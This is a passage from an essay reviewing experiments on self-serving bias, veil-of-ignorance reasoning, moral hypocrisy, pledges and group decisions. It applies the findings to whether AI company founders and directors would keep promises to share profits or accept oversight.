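Most of these dilemmas gave participants no personal reason to favor one side. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021) used one in which participants' own ages could give them such a reason. A hospital has one ventilator left. A 65-year-old patient arrived first and a 25-year-old moments later, and whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. The study surveyed Americans during a peak of the pandemic, when hospitals feared this kind of shortage. Participants in the veil group first imagined having an equal chance of being either patient. All participants then judged whether it was acceptable for the doctor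 to give the ventilator to the younger patient.

In the first study, with 414 people, 66 percent of the veil group and 53 percent of the controls found this acceptable. The second study, with 1,256 people, was large enough to compare age groups.

| Found it acceptable to save the younger patient | Control group | After reasoning behind the veil |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 30 | 66% | 62% |
| Aged 31 to 59 | 47% | 61% |
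| Aged 60 and over | 33% | 62% |

In the control group, approval fell with age, as one would expect if people's own prospects influenced their judgement. After the veil exercise, the three age groups gave almost the same answer. Young people, whose interests already favoured saving the younger patient, hardly changed their answers. The change among people over 60 is encouraging for a reader interested in winners, because they ended up approving a policy that would count against them.

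Huang and colleagues write that the exercise "completely eliminated" self-serving bias among older participants, which is a lot to conclude from 37 people over 60 in the veil group. The true approval rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 76 percent. The analysis also excluded anyone who failed a comprehension check, about 45 percent of the veil group and 13 percent of the controls. When the researchers included everyone, approval among the over-60s was 33 percent in the control group and 55 percent in the veil group. That difference is still large, but older participants' approval no longer quite matches that of younger ones.

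The exercise may have removed a bias, or it may have changed a moral opinion. Older people may prefer "first come, first served" because they have lived by that rule for longer, or because they dislike any policy that ranks patients by age. Either way, no older participant lost access to a ventilator by approving of saving the younger patient.

The second study helps with the worry about consistency. Among participants aged 18 to 30 in the veil group, 83 percent said they would want the doctor to save the younger patient if they didn't know which patient they were, but only 62 percent then judged this morally acceptable. Many of them therefore did not simply repeat their first answer. Among the over-60s, the overall rate was 62 percent for both questions.

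The researchers call saving the younger patient the utilitarian choice because it saves 55 years of life instead of 15. It would also appeal to someone who wanted to protect the worst off over a whole lifetime, because the shorter of the two lives lasts 65 years if the younger patient gets the ventilator and 25 if the older one does. Harsanyi's reasoning and a concern for the worst off therefore support the same choice, which may be one reason people found it easy to accept.

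### Stated views and paid choices

Kurschilgen (2023), in *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, compared what people judged right behind a veil of ignorance with the choices they later made for money. In Bonn, 320 participants acting as dictators each made 36 choices between two ways of dividing tokens with a recipient. One option always gave the dictator 10 more tokens. In one task, the dictator could take 170 and leave the recipient 70, or take 160 and leave 88. In other tasks, dictators had less than the recipient and could give up 10 tokens either to raise the recipient's amount further or to lower it towards their own.

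Before they knew who would be a dictator, some participants privately stated which option they found morally right in each of the 36 tasks. These answers earned them nothing. The computer then assigned the roles, and the dictators faced the same tasks for money, with their earlier answers on the screen. A baseline group made the paid choices without being asked what was morally right.

Dictators who had stated a moral view gave up an average of 71 tokens over the 36 tasks, against 37 in the baseline group. In two further groups, Kurschilgen showed participants the choices of earlier dictators, which were mostly selfish. This made no significant difference, and stating a view still raised the average sacrifice, from 32 tokens to 60. In the Exclusion Game, by contrast, people's restraint was closely tied to what they expected of the others. These dictators had made no agreement that other people's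 selfishness could release them from.

The reflection also made people's choices differ more. Of the dictators who had stated a view, 47 percent mainly wanted to increase the total, 18 percent wanted to help whoever was poorer, 18 percent wanted equality and 14 percent thought it right to be selfish. The most committed supporters of a larger total would give up 10 tokens to raise a richer recipient's payment from 120 to 204, and the most committed egalitarians would give up 10 to cut a richer recipient's payment from 180 to 96. Where these ideals conflict, the spread of choices was about a third wider among people who had stated a view.

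Kurschilgen's model explains why less selfishness can mean more disagreement. Leaving out the influence of other people's behaviour, it puts a person's action at a weighted average of the selfish action and her moral ideal:

action = (c × selfish action + m × moral ideal) / (c + m)

Here c is the weight a person gives to money and m the weight she gives to morality. Suppose the selfish action is 0, one person's ideal is +90 and another's is −90. If c is 3 and m is 1, they act at +22.5 and −22.5, 45 apart. If reflection raises m to 2, they act at +36 and −36, 72 apart, because selfishness had been keeping them closer together. Founders who reflected sincerely on how to share the gains of AI might diverge in the same way, with one resolving to maximize the total and another to put the poorest first.

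Even after reflecting, people gave up less than they had said was right. Across the groups that did and did not see other people's choices, dictators would have given up about 102 tokens on average if they had followed their stated views exactly. They gave up about 65, compared with about 35 in the matching baseline groups. Stating a view therefore closed a little under half of the gap between ordinary behaviour and what people said was right.

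Most participants kept their ideals but sacrificed less for them than they had endorsed. Those who favoured a larger total had endorsed sacrifices worth 137 tokens but made sacrifices worth 96, while egalitarians had endorsed 129 and sacrificed 66. Neither group moved significantly towards the other's ideal. All but one of the people who had said selfishness was right then acted entirely selfishly.

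The sums were tiny. A hundred tokens were worth €1, and the computer paid out only one task in nine, so a dictator who followed her stated views would have lost about 11 cents on average. Dictators saved about 4 cents by not fully following those views.

It isn't clear how much of the change in behaviour came from the veil. No group answered the moral question after learning their roles, so thinking about right and wrong may have been enough to cause the change. The reminders on the screen may also have shamed some people into consistency. The dictators learned their role and began choosing for money at the same time, so either could explain the gap between their opinions and their actions.

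Weidinger and colleagues' participants already knew their new fields when they said they would stand by the prioritarian principle, so the test lacked only a financial cost. If people fall short of their own principles to save a few cents, probably fewer than the 66 percent who said they would stand by theirs would have done so if they had to pay.

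## How people keep a principle and change what it requires

The dictators in Kurschilgen's experiment could see on their screens exactly what they had said was right in each task. Principles outside the laboratory are rarely that precise. Someone who has promised to share fairly still has to work out what a fair share is, and she can keep the principle while coming to believe that it requires less of her.

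Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, describe a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Messick and Sentis. One person had worked seven hours for $25, and participants said how much another person should get for ten hours. On average, participants thought $35.24 was fair when told that they had worked the ten hours themselves, and $30.29 when told that the other person had. Equal hourly pay would have meant $35.71, and equal pay per person $25. Both are recognisable ideas of fairness, and participants leaned towards the one that suited them.

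Self-serving bias is the tendency to judge as fair whatever favours oneself, often sincerely. Because of it, a person's endorsement of a principle is a poor guide to whether she will comply with it. If her idea of a fair share has shrunk, she will still say, truthfully, that she believes in fair shares.

### Learning one's role before or after the evidence

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer tested whether such a bias can stop people from reaching an agreement that would benefit them both. Pairs of law and public policy students negotiated over a real accident case from Texas, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. Both students read the same 27 pages of evidence, and each knew the other had read them. Before negotiating, each privately wrote down what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement,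 and guessed how much a judge who had read the same file had awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the actual award earned a $1 bonus.

The students then had 30 minutes to settle, with sealed offers every five minutes. If they failed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied. According to Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, every $10,000 in the case was worth $1, the defendant started with $10, and each student in a pair that never settled paid $25,000 in legal fees. Without a settlement, the plaintiff went home with about 56 cents and the defendant with $4.44. If they had settled at the judge's figure in the first round, they would have had $3.06 and $6.94. A student who overrated her own case was therefore likely to earn less.

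Some students learned their role before they opened the file. Others read the file, wrote down their figures for a fair settlement and for the judge's award, and learned their role just before the bargaining began. Landeo (2014) summarises the results in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*. When students knew their role from the start, plaintiffs named significantly higher figures than defendants on both questions. These pairs also settled less often and took longer to reach agreement than pairs who learned their roles late.

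In an earlier experiment with the same case, published in 1993, all participants knew their roles before reading about it. According to Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, plaintiffs put the fair settlement $17,709 higher than defendants did, a gap of more than half the judge's award, even though the question asked for a neutral third party's view.

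Changing the timing comes close to testing the veil directly. All the students knew their role and had read the same evidence by the time they bargained. The groups differed only in whether they had formed their opinion of the case before or after learning which side they were on. In the redistribution experiments, people's preferences shifted as soon as they learned their position, but here a judgement formed behind a veil seems to have survived into a negotiation in which each side wanted a better deal. Autor's explanation is that people find it easier to read new information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they already have.

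The students' ratings of the arguments support this. After bargaining, they rated how much weight a judge would give to eight arguments for each side. Those who had known their role from the start favored their own side more, even though everyone knew their role by then. The negotiations may have contributed to this difference, since a student who has just failed to settle has a reason to think her opponent unreasonable.

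The veil was only partial, because the students knew they would be one of two people in a particular dispute. They also never agreed on a rule, and settling usually benefited both of them. The experiment therefore shows that people can keep an impartial judgement after learning their position, but not that they will make a sacrifice for it.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, replicated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles first again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original. A Bayesian comparison of how well different hypotheses fitted the new data gave most of the credibility to there being no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless call the replication successful. They also found that the way participants weighed the legal arguments in their own favour accounted for the whole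 difference in settlements. Calling the replication successful seems generous, because the direction of the effect held up but its original size is not reliable.

### What corrects the bias

Telling people about the bias does not help much. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff had found earlier that participants who learned about it expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. So in their 1997 experiment they asked some participants to list the weaknesses in their own case. The experiment used the accident case again, with 49 pairs of business students who knew their roles and whose course grades depended on the outcome. Only 4 percent of pairs failed to settle with the list, compared with 35 percent without it. Plaintiffs predicted a higher award than defendants did in both groups, but the gap was $4,676 with the list and $21,783 without it.

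Stark and Milyavsky ran a similar exercise with 468 students from 12 American law schools, who acted as lawyers for one side. They raised the sums in the case by half to allow for inflation, and asked what the students themselves considered fair, without mentioning a neutral third party.

| Average gap between the plaintiff's and the defendant's lawyers | Predicted award | Fair settlement |
|---|---|---|
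| No list | $8,172 | $16,351 |
| After listing weaknesses | –$3,065 | $15,684 |

Listing weaknesses removed the bias from students' predictions but left their views of fairness almost unchanged. A student who notices a weakness in her case has a reason to lower her prediction, since it can turn out to be wrong, but she can still think that her client deserves the money. The published results of the 1997 experiment cover the list's effect only on predictions, so participants may have settled because they feared losing in court and still disagreed just as much about what was fair.

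The bias was stronger in students who strongly preferred clear answers over ambiguity, but only about 11 percent of the sample were comfortable enough with ambiguity to show no significant bias about fairness.

Paying people to be accurate doesn't seem to remove the bias either. Stark and Milyavsky cite an experiment by Engel and Glöckner in which students playing prosecutors and defence lawyers could earn €100 for accurately predicting a court's ruling, and were just as biased. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2014) describes another study in which participants investigated a case of cheating for either a university or the accused student. They were told to be fair and objective, but their judgements still favoured the side they worked for. Spamann (2024) found the bias in law students after 40 minutes or less as advocates on a legal question, and a simple intervention did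 not remove it. A company's lawyers and policy staff could likewise come to believe in the position they were hired to defend.

Professional negotiators seem to show the same bias. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of pay talks in Pennsylvania that asked teachers' unions and school boards which other districts they considered comparable to their own. A union and a board can agree that teachers should earn what teachers in comparable districts earn, and then disagree about which districts those are. Their answers showed a self-serving bias, which the study linked to strikes. Autor warns that the negotiators may have chosen their answers strategically and that something else could explain the link to strikes, since this was a survey and not an experiment.

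### Moral hypocrisy and strategic ignorance

A person who takes more than her share may have persuaded herself that it is fair, or she may know that it isn't. In *Fair Shares*, Konow (2000) tried to separate these possibilities using dictator games in which people had worked for the money. Many people accept what Konow calls the accountability principle, that shares should reflect what each person controls, such as effort, but not what she can't, such as an assigned rate of pay. People who divided money between two strangers followed this principle, but those who divided it between themselves and someone else departed from it in their own favour.

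Konow concluded that the dictators partly took more than they thought fair and partly changed their minds about what was fair. The theory behind this is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs. A dictator can reduce the discomfort by giving more, but she keeps more money if she reduces it by deciding that she owes less.

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues studied a more calculating motive, which they called moral hypocrisy, the desire to appear fair while avoiding the sacrifice fairness requires. In experiments in the 1990s, they asked each participant to divide two tasks between herself and a stranger. One task offered a chance to win a prize and the other was dull. The researchers provided a coin and suggested that tossing it might be fair. Many participants tossed it in private, but far more than half of them still gave themselves the better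 task. Tossing the coin let them feel they had used a fair procedure, however it landed.

People can also avoid finding out whether they are being unfair. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. In one version, they knew that the other person would get $1 if they took $6 and $5 if they took $5. Most took the $5. In another version, they weren't told whether the other person's two payments had been swapped, which would make taking $6 better for both. They could find out by clicking a button for free, and anyone who simply wanted the other person to do well would always have clicked. Many didn't, and selfish choices became more common.

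*Do I Really Want to Know?* (2011) reports an experiment on a similar choice. Most people who had been generous when they knew the other person's payoff chose not to learn it when they had the option. Apparently, they had been generous partly to avoid seeing themselves act selfishly.

This matters for promises to accept oversight, because outside testing and disclosure produce knowledge that people may prefer to avoid. A developer that had promised never to release a dangerous model could avoid looking hard for dangers and still believe it had kept its promise.

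But people don't use every excuse they have. *Redistribution and beliefs about the source of income inequality* (Valero, 2021) cites several experiments that found no self-serving excuses. In one, by van der Weele and colleagues, people who had received a kindness did not use an available excuse to avoid returning it. In another, by Bartling and Özdemir, people did not use the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" where a social norm condemned the act. A company racing its rivals could easily make that argument, so it may matter whether its industry has such a norm.

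### Whether winners talk themselves into deserving it

Most people, like the students in Durante and colleagues' study, think it is fairer to keep money they earned than money they didn't. A winner who is about to be asked to share therefore has a reason to believe she earned hers. Valero tested whether winners convince themselves that they earned the money.

In the experiment, 380 students in Zurich were paired and had 20 minutes to count the digit 1 in as many grids as they could. Each pair also took part in a lottery. One member then received 30 Swiss francs and the other nothing, but neither learned whether the work or the lottery had decided this. A computer had randomly set the percentage chance that the work would decide who got the money in each pair. Participants guessed this number, and an honest guess gave them the best chance of winning 4 francs. The member with 30 francs could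 then give the other up to 15.

Half the participants knew before guessing that winners would later have the chance to share the money, and the rest found out afterwards. If winners exaggerate the role of work to excuse keeping the money, winners who knew in advance should have guessed that work played a larger role.

Valero's model, which draws on Konow's idea of dissonance, shows what a winner could gain by deceiving herself. In the model, it is fair to share equally if luck decided the incomes and to share nothing if work did, so

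fair transfer = (1 – p) × half the money

where p is the winner's belief about the chance that work decided. A winner who puts p at 59 percent thinks she owes 6.15 francs. If she can talk herself up to 69 percent, she owes only 4.65. Believing something she has reason to doubt makes her uncomfortable, and the discomfort grows faster the further she goes, so she stops at

distorted p = honest p + (γ × money) / (2μ)

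where γ is the weight she gives to money and μ is how much she dislikes deceiving herself. If the money doubles, so does the distortion, which would be bad news for promises about very large fortunes.

But the experiment found no such distortion. Winners who knew they could share later estimated, on average, a 60 percent chance that work had decided the outcome, and those who did not know estimated 59 percent (p = 0.73). The two groups gave away about 3.8 and 4.2 francs respectively, a difference that is also consistent with chance. The margin of error on the guesses runs from roughly 3 points lower to 6 points higher, so the result is compatible with a small distortion but not a large one.

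Winners overrated their work whether or not they had a financial reason to. Among participants who did not know about the sharing, winners put the chance that work had decided the outcome at 59 percent, and losers put it at 46 percent. Valero attributes this to overconfidence and the wish for a good self-image. Winners who put the chance higher gave away less money, by about 0.6 francs for every ten percentage points. So a successful person may share less because she sincerely overrates her own contribution, even if she wasn't looking for an excuse.

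This null result may not conflict with the bargaining experiments. Valero asked about a fact and paid participants for accuracy, whereas Stark and Milyavsky found the most stubborn bias in judgements about fairness, which nobody can check against a right answer. Valero also suggests that winners might deceive themselves more if they knew less about where their income came from. Many winners may not have needed an excuse because they could keep all 30 francs without explaining themselves to anyone, whereas a company that breaks a public promise usually has to explain itself.

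### Four questions about a revised promise

Changing a promise is sometimes justified, because circumstances change and a rule that people wrote when they knew very little may turn out to harm those it was supposed to help. But people can be sincere and still biased in their own favor, so a reviser's good intentions don't show that a change is justified. Examining the change itself is more useful, and that includes changes AI developers have made.

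Suppose an AI company promised, before it had any customers, to pay a tenth of its profits into a public fund. Ten years later it is very profitable. Its directors announce that they always meant the promise to benefit the public, that cheaper AI will do this better than a fund, and that they will spend the money on data centres instead.

One test is whether the exception was stated in advance. If the original promise had said that payments would stop in any year when the company made a loss, its founders would have set that limit before they knew how the company would do, much like the students who judged the accident case before learning their role. This company's promise contained no exception for finding a better use for the money, so the directors thought of that exception when they already stood to gain from it. They may still be right, since nobody can foresee everything. A vague clause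 such as "unless circumstances change" would have been little better, because it would have left all the interpretation until later.

Here the directors decide whether the exception applies, and they probably own shares. In the bargaining experiments, neither warnings nor payment for accuracy made interested people impartial, so the directors' confidence in their own fairness is weak evidence that they are fair. An outsider would be better, but only one with no attachment to the company, since even the outsiders in Aguiar and colleagues' study favoured whoever shared their position.

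Revisions that mostly favour the reviser may be biased, but a single change that saves the company money proves very little. If honest revisions were equally likely to help or hurt the company, six in a row would help it by chance only 1 time in 64. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff used the same reasoning to recognise bias. Plaintiffs who had listed the weaknesses in their own case were about as likely to predict a lower award than the defendant did as a higher one, while in the other pairs the plaintiff nearly always predicted more. Honest revisions can also run in one direction, such as when costs rise across an industry, so a lopsided record is a reason to look more closely at each change.

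A company that changes what its principle requires can be judged partly by whether it compensates the people who lose by the change. If the data centres do more good than the fund, the company should be able to give some of the gain to the people the fund would have paid. Its argument is more believable if it offers to do so, because the offer would cost it something. It would also have to find out who those people are and how much they lose, so it could not stay ignorant of the harm, as many of the dictators in Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment chose to. Compensation works less well for promises about oversight, because if a company skips a safety test it had promised, the people it puts at risk may never know that they have lost anything.

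Suppose another company's original promise allowed it to stop payments in any year when it made a loss. It did so one year, after an independent auditor had confirmed the loss, and made up the missing money later. The fund would have received nothing from either company that year, but only the first would have given the public a reason to doubt its next promise.

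## Evidence from people and groups with real advantages

Most participants who kept or broke an agreement in these experiments were students, and keeping it cost them a few euros at most. A director of a leading AI company decides with other directors, may have a fortune at stake, and may have made the promise years ago. Researchers have studied such conditions separately, in lottery winners, students at elite universities, people who pledge money to charity, and groups that decide together or through an agent.

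### Lottery winners and the taxes they would pay

Like Vuletich and colleagues' game, lotteries make people richer by luck, but the sums matter outside a laboratory. Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006), in *Personal Income and Attitudes toward Redistribution*, interviewed 342 people who had won a lottery in an eastern American state between 1983 and 2000. Those who had won more were more hostile to estate taxes (taxes on what someone leaves at death) and marginally more hostile to redistribution. Bigger and smaller winners hardly differed in their broader views on economic inequality and social insurance. According to the blog post *How Does Winning the Lottery Affect Ideology?*, the results on three of the four general questions about inequality ran opposite to what was expected. All the interviews took place after the win, so they could not show whether anyone's views had changed.

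In *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, Powdthavee and Oswald (2014) tracked how people's political support changed after lottery wins, using a British survey that questioned the same people every year. The survey recorded 541 wins of £500 or more by people who supported either Labour or the Conservatives. Among people who had not favoured the Conservatives the year before, nearly 18 percent of those who won more than £500 switched to them, compared with 13 percent of those who won nothing. On a seven-point scale from very strong support for Labour to very strong support for the Conservatives, a win of that size moved people about 0.13 points to the right. The effect appeared mainly in men.

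The change is surprisingly large for a few hundred pounds. The survey did not record how many tickets people bought, and people who buy more tickets tend to win more. Comparing each person with herself over time removes lasting differences between gamblers and others, but someone might start gambling more in the same year that her politics change for another reason. The claim that money makes people inegalitarian has weaker support, because in their discussion Powdthavee and Oswald link the belief that wealth is already fairly shared to rises in household income, which happen for many reasons besides luck.

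The strongest evidence comes from Sweden. In *Pocketbook Politics* (2024), Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues surveyed 3,362 lottery players between five and 22 years after the draws. The players had won a total of $277 million. The researchers compared big winners with players who had the same chance of winning, and the questionnaire did not mention lotteries. Sweden had abolished its taxes on wealth, inheritance and property a decade before the survey, and politicians were still debating whether to bring them back.

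| Proposal | Change in support per $100,000 won, in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Bring back the wealth tax | –0.057 (–0.084 to –0.030) |
| Bring back the inheritance tax | –0.036 (–0.065 to –0.007) |
| Bring back the property tax | –0.030 (–0.059 to –0.001) |
| Reduce income differences | –0.021 (–0.054 to 0.012) |

These shifts are small compared with how widely people's answers vary, which is what a standard deviation measures. But $100,000 is also a fairly small sum over a lifetime, about $6,000 a year if spread over 20 years. After adjusting for that, Brännlund and colleagues found that lottery money changed views on these taxes at least as much as the difference between richer and poorer Swedes would predict. Self-interest could therefore fully explain why wealthy people dislike such taxes.

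The Swedish figures don't establish that winners keep their general principles and object only when they would have to pay. Under the old wealth tax, someone who won $100,000 would have owed up to $803 a year. A company could follow the same pattern by continuing to support shared prosperity while opposing every particular way of paying for it. Brännlund and colleagues do report no change in support for redistribution, but their measure also covers aid to rural areas, a six-hour working day and equality between women and men. On the question about income differences, the estimate is close to the one for the property tax, and the two intervals largely overlap.

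The winners did not come to believe more strongly that success depends on hard work. If anything, they believed it slightly less, and the margin of error rules out more than a tiny shift in the self-serving direction. This agrees with Valero's finding that winners did not convince themselves that they deserved their money.

These studies provide little evidence about the effects of great wealth. Only eight of the Swedish respondents had won more than $1 million, and excluding prizes above about $580,000 leaves the estimated effect on views about capital taxes too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The winners' opinions moved towards their interests even though one person's view will not decide whether a country taxes wealth. A director whose vote decides whether her company pays has a stronger incentive to change her mind. But unlike the winners, she may have made a promise, and she may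 also have a reputation to protect.

### Future lawyers and executives

Lottery winners are mostly ordinary people who became richer, but people who run large companies have often come through selective universities and careers, so they may have differed from the general population before they had any power. *The Distributional Preferences of an Elite* (Fisman, Jakiela, Kariv and Markovits, 2015) compared 208 students at Yale Law School with 309 Americans aged 40 or under. Everyone played a dictator game for real money in which the cost of giving kept changing. Each dollar a player gave up could bring the other person anything from 10 cents to $10 (Boston University, *Why Money Flows Uphill*).

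Varying how much the other person receives for each dollar a dictator gives up can show whether she wants equality or the largest total. Suppose she has $10. If each dollar she gives up becomes $2 for the other person, she can equalise their payments by giving up $3.33. If each dollar becomes 50 cents, she has to give up $6.67 to equalise them. Someone who wants the largest total gives up all $10 in the first case and nothing in the second, while a selfish person gives up nothing in either.

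More than 30 percent of the Yale students kept nearly all the money in every round, about twice the share in the broader sample. Almost 80 percent tended to favor a larger total over equality, compared with just under half of the other Americans, according to The Practice's *Economic Inequality* (2015). The students' stated politics were a poor guide to how they divided money, since more than nine in ten called themselves Democrats, the party that Americans usually associate with economic equality.

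The students' choices in the game predicted their later careers. Those who favoured equality were more likely to go on to work for nonprofits, and those who favoured a larger total were more likely to join the private sector. So a game with small stakes can measure a preference that matters in career choices. The game also shows whether people share when they know they have the advantage, which is the evidence Kariv and Zame's theorem gives a reason to look at. About a third of these future lawyers behaved like Ann, the selfish voter in the earlier example, who supports an equal rule only until she learns that she has the advantage.

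However, Fisman told Boston University that the study does not show where the students' attitudes came from, so it is not evidence that privilege made them selfish. The study's conclusion about policy is also much broader than its data. Fisman and colleagues suggest that elites' preferences help explain why American governments have done so little about inequality, a claim The Practice calls debatable.

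Players who divide the money in dictator games have their own money to lose, so their choices mix selfishness with their ideas of fairness. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025) removed the self-interest by asking 271 MBA students at Cornell to divide money between pairs of online workers. In each pair, one worker started with $6 and the other with nothing, and the student could move any amount from the first to the second. In one version the first worker had won a coin toss, and in another she had done more work. In a third she had won a coin toss, but each dollar taken from her gave the other worker only 50 cents.

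Preuss and colleagues measured the result with the Gini coefficient, which for two people is the difference between their incomes divided by the total. It is 0 if their incomes are equal and 1 if one person has all the income.

| Average Gini coefficient after redistribution | MBA students | Americans in an earlier study |
|---|---|---|
| Luck decided, redistribution free | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Luck decided, half of any transfer lost | 0.64 | 0.37 |

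The MBA students' Gini of 0.43 leaves the lucky worker with about $4.30 and the other with $1.70, while 0.36 leaves them with about $4.10 and $1.90. This small gap could be chance, since the margin of error on the MBA figure alone is about 0.08, although business undergraduates at the same university produced a similar figure of 0.41. The difference in how the groups responded to waste is much clearer. When half of each transfer was lost, the MBA students accepted far more inequality, while the loss made almost no difference to other Americans. But only about 56 percent of the MBA students were born in the United States, so nationality may account for some of the contrast.

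The MBA students, like Americans generally, accepted more inequality when it came from work than when it came from luck. But many thought luck still gave a worker some claim to the money. About one in five redistributed more when luck had decided the outcome than when work had, but still left the lucky worker with more.

The students were dividing other people's money, so these results are about what future executives would choose as a fair rule, not whether they would comply with a rule that went against their own interests. An executive with these views might sincerely promise less than the public would want, and then keep the promise in full. She might also be easier to persuade that an old promise has become wasteful. The directors in the earlier example spent the public fund's money on data centres because they thought it would do more good there, a kind of reason to which MBA students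 give a lot of weight. They could have been sincere even if self-serving bias affected how they judged the costs.

### Promising now and paying later

None of these people had promised to give anything away. Charities often deal with such promises, and the delay between promise and payment changes how people behave. In *Time inconsistent charitable giving*, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021) asked people in a laboratory to give $5 of their participation fee to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households. In the group asked to give that day, 31 percent agreed. A second group also decided that day, but their gift would come out of their fee a week later, and 45 percent agreed. Nobody in the second group could back out, so the difference comes from people's greater willingness to commit to a later gift.

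Andreoni and Serra-Garcia's explanation is that people enjoy looking generous as soon as they agree to give, but bear the cost only when they pay. Suppose a donor is asked for $5. Helping the charity is worth $2 to her, and looking generous is worth $2 each time the experimenter sees her gift. If she had to pay today, she would get $4 of satisfaction for $5, so she would refuse. If she could agree now and pay next week, she would look generous on both visits and get $6, so she would agree. But if she could reconsider next week, she would again compare $4 with $5 and keep the money.

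A second experiment let people choose how firmly to commit themselves. Those who agreed to give later but refused to give immediately were more likely to want the freedom to change their minds. Among people who agreed in advance, those who preferred to be held to their decision were more likely to make the same choice later. This suggests that if a company's founders could have made an early promise legally binding and chose not to, their choice is some evidence that they doubted they would want to keep it.

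In *The Pledging Puzzle*, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2021) studied promises that people could break. Participants could give immediately, refuse, or pledge to give at a second meeting a week later. Of those who pledged, 70 percent then kept their money. The share of people who eventually gave was 35 percent when pledges were allowed and 31 percent when they were not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

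This rate is worse than in the Exclusion Game, where about half of the active players kept their agreement. But anyone firmly committed to the charity could give on the first day, so the people who pledged instead were mostly undecided or reluctant to say no to someone's face. Founders who promise a share of future profits can't pay until there are profits, so their promises come from both committed and reluctant people. The 70 percent figure therefore probably overstates how many founders would default.

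A thank-you email made people considerably more likely to keep their pledges. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia sent it to randomly chosen pledgers within an hour of the first meeting, and fewer than half of those who received it broke their pledge. The email added no penalty or legal obligation, but it may have made refusing more embarrassing or made people feel closer to the charity. If an email can have that effect over a week, public attention might help keep a company to its word, though the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts or whether it would hold if keeping the pledge cost much more.

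### The Giving Pledge

Some very rich people have publicly made a similar promise. In 2010 Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge, whose signatories promise to give most of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. The organisers describe it as a moral commitment, not a legal contract. The signatories, who now include some founders of AI companies, are not behind a veil, because they know they are rich when they sign. But they don't know how much richer they will become.

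The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning American think tank critical of billionaires' philanthropy, assessed the pledge's record in *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025). Of the 57 Americans who signed in 2010, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 166 percent after inflation. The institute judged that only one living couple in the original group, John and Laura Arnold, had already given enough to fulfil the pledge. By its count, eight of 22 American signatories who had died had fulfilled theirs.

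The organisers called the report misleading and said that it used incomplete data and left out significant forms of giving. In response to the figures on living donors, signatories can also point out that the pledge allows them to wait until they die, that giving away billions carefully takes time, and that money they invest now may pay for larger gifts later. The figures for signatories who have died are stronger evidence, but estates can take years to settle and some bequests are private.

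Even with complete data, people could disagree about who had fulfilled the pledge. Suppose a signatory with $10 billion earns 8 percent a year on her investments and gives away 4 percent of her wealth each year. After 15 years she would have given $8 billion and have $18 billion left. Her gifts would equal 80 percent of what she had when she signed, but only 31 percent of the $26 billion she could have given. She would have exceeded her pledge by the first measure but still be far short of it by the second.

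The pledge's wording also lets donors count a gift once it leaves their own hands, even if it goes to their own foundation. A donor who puts shares into her foundation can't take them back for herself, but she may control them for decades, because American law generally requires private foundations to pay out only about 5 percent of their assets a year. Critics therefore prefer to count what reaches working charities.

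So we can't calculate a compliance rate for the Giving Pledge to compare with the laboratory results. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia's pledgers had promised to pay on a fixed date, so the experimenters could tell who had kept the promise. A billionaire who signs the Giving Pledge can put off fulfilling it for the rest of her life without breaking it. A company that promises to share its gains without saying when, or how it will measure them, gives itself the same freedom.

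### Groups that decide together

A billionaire can decide alone what to do about her pledge, but companies make most large decisions in groups. Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter reviewed experiments on group decisions in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (2012). They found that groups tend to reason better about strategy than individuals do and are often more selfish.

In the ultimatum game, one side proposes how to divide a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Bornstein and Yaniv found that groups of three offered less than individuals did and were willing to accept less. In the trust game, one side can send money, which the experimenter triples, and the other side decides how much to return. Groups generally send less than individuals do.

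Strategy could explain these results even if groups care about other people as much as individuals do. A group may offer less because it has worked out that the other side will accept less, and it may send less because it expects to get little back. The dictator game removes these strategic reasons because the other side can't respond, but findings from it conflict. Cason and Mui (1997) found that pairs tended to follow their more generous member. Luhan, Kocher and Sutter (2009) found that teams gave less than individuals, and that the most selfish member had the most influence.

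Who takes part in the conversation may explain some of the variation. In the UCLA experiment on redistribution, high earners became much more generous after an anonymous chat that included the low earners. When a board discusses whether to honour a promise to the public, the people who would benefit are usually absent. Directors can also tell themselves that keeping the money is loyal because it protects their staff and shareholders. They may be partly right, since directors owe legal duties to the company and staff may have accepted shares in place of higher pay.

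### Letting someone else take the money

People can also be selfish without making the selfish decision themselves. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) had participants play a repeated dictator game. Some participants divided the money themselves, and others hired an agent to do it. The agents competed to be hired and earned more when more participants chose them. Recipients got significantly less when agents made the decisions, in many cases close to nothing.

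A participant who wanted more money didn't have to tell anyone to be unfair. She could switch to an agent who shared less, and agents who shared generously lost customers. Participants could feel that the agent had made the decision, while agents could feel that they were only giving customers what they wanted. Other people may accept this division of responsibility. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher found that people who lost money through an unfair decision mostly punished whoever made it, and were more lenient towards someone who had delegated it.

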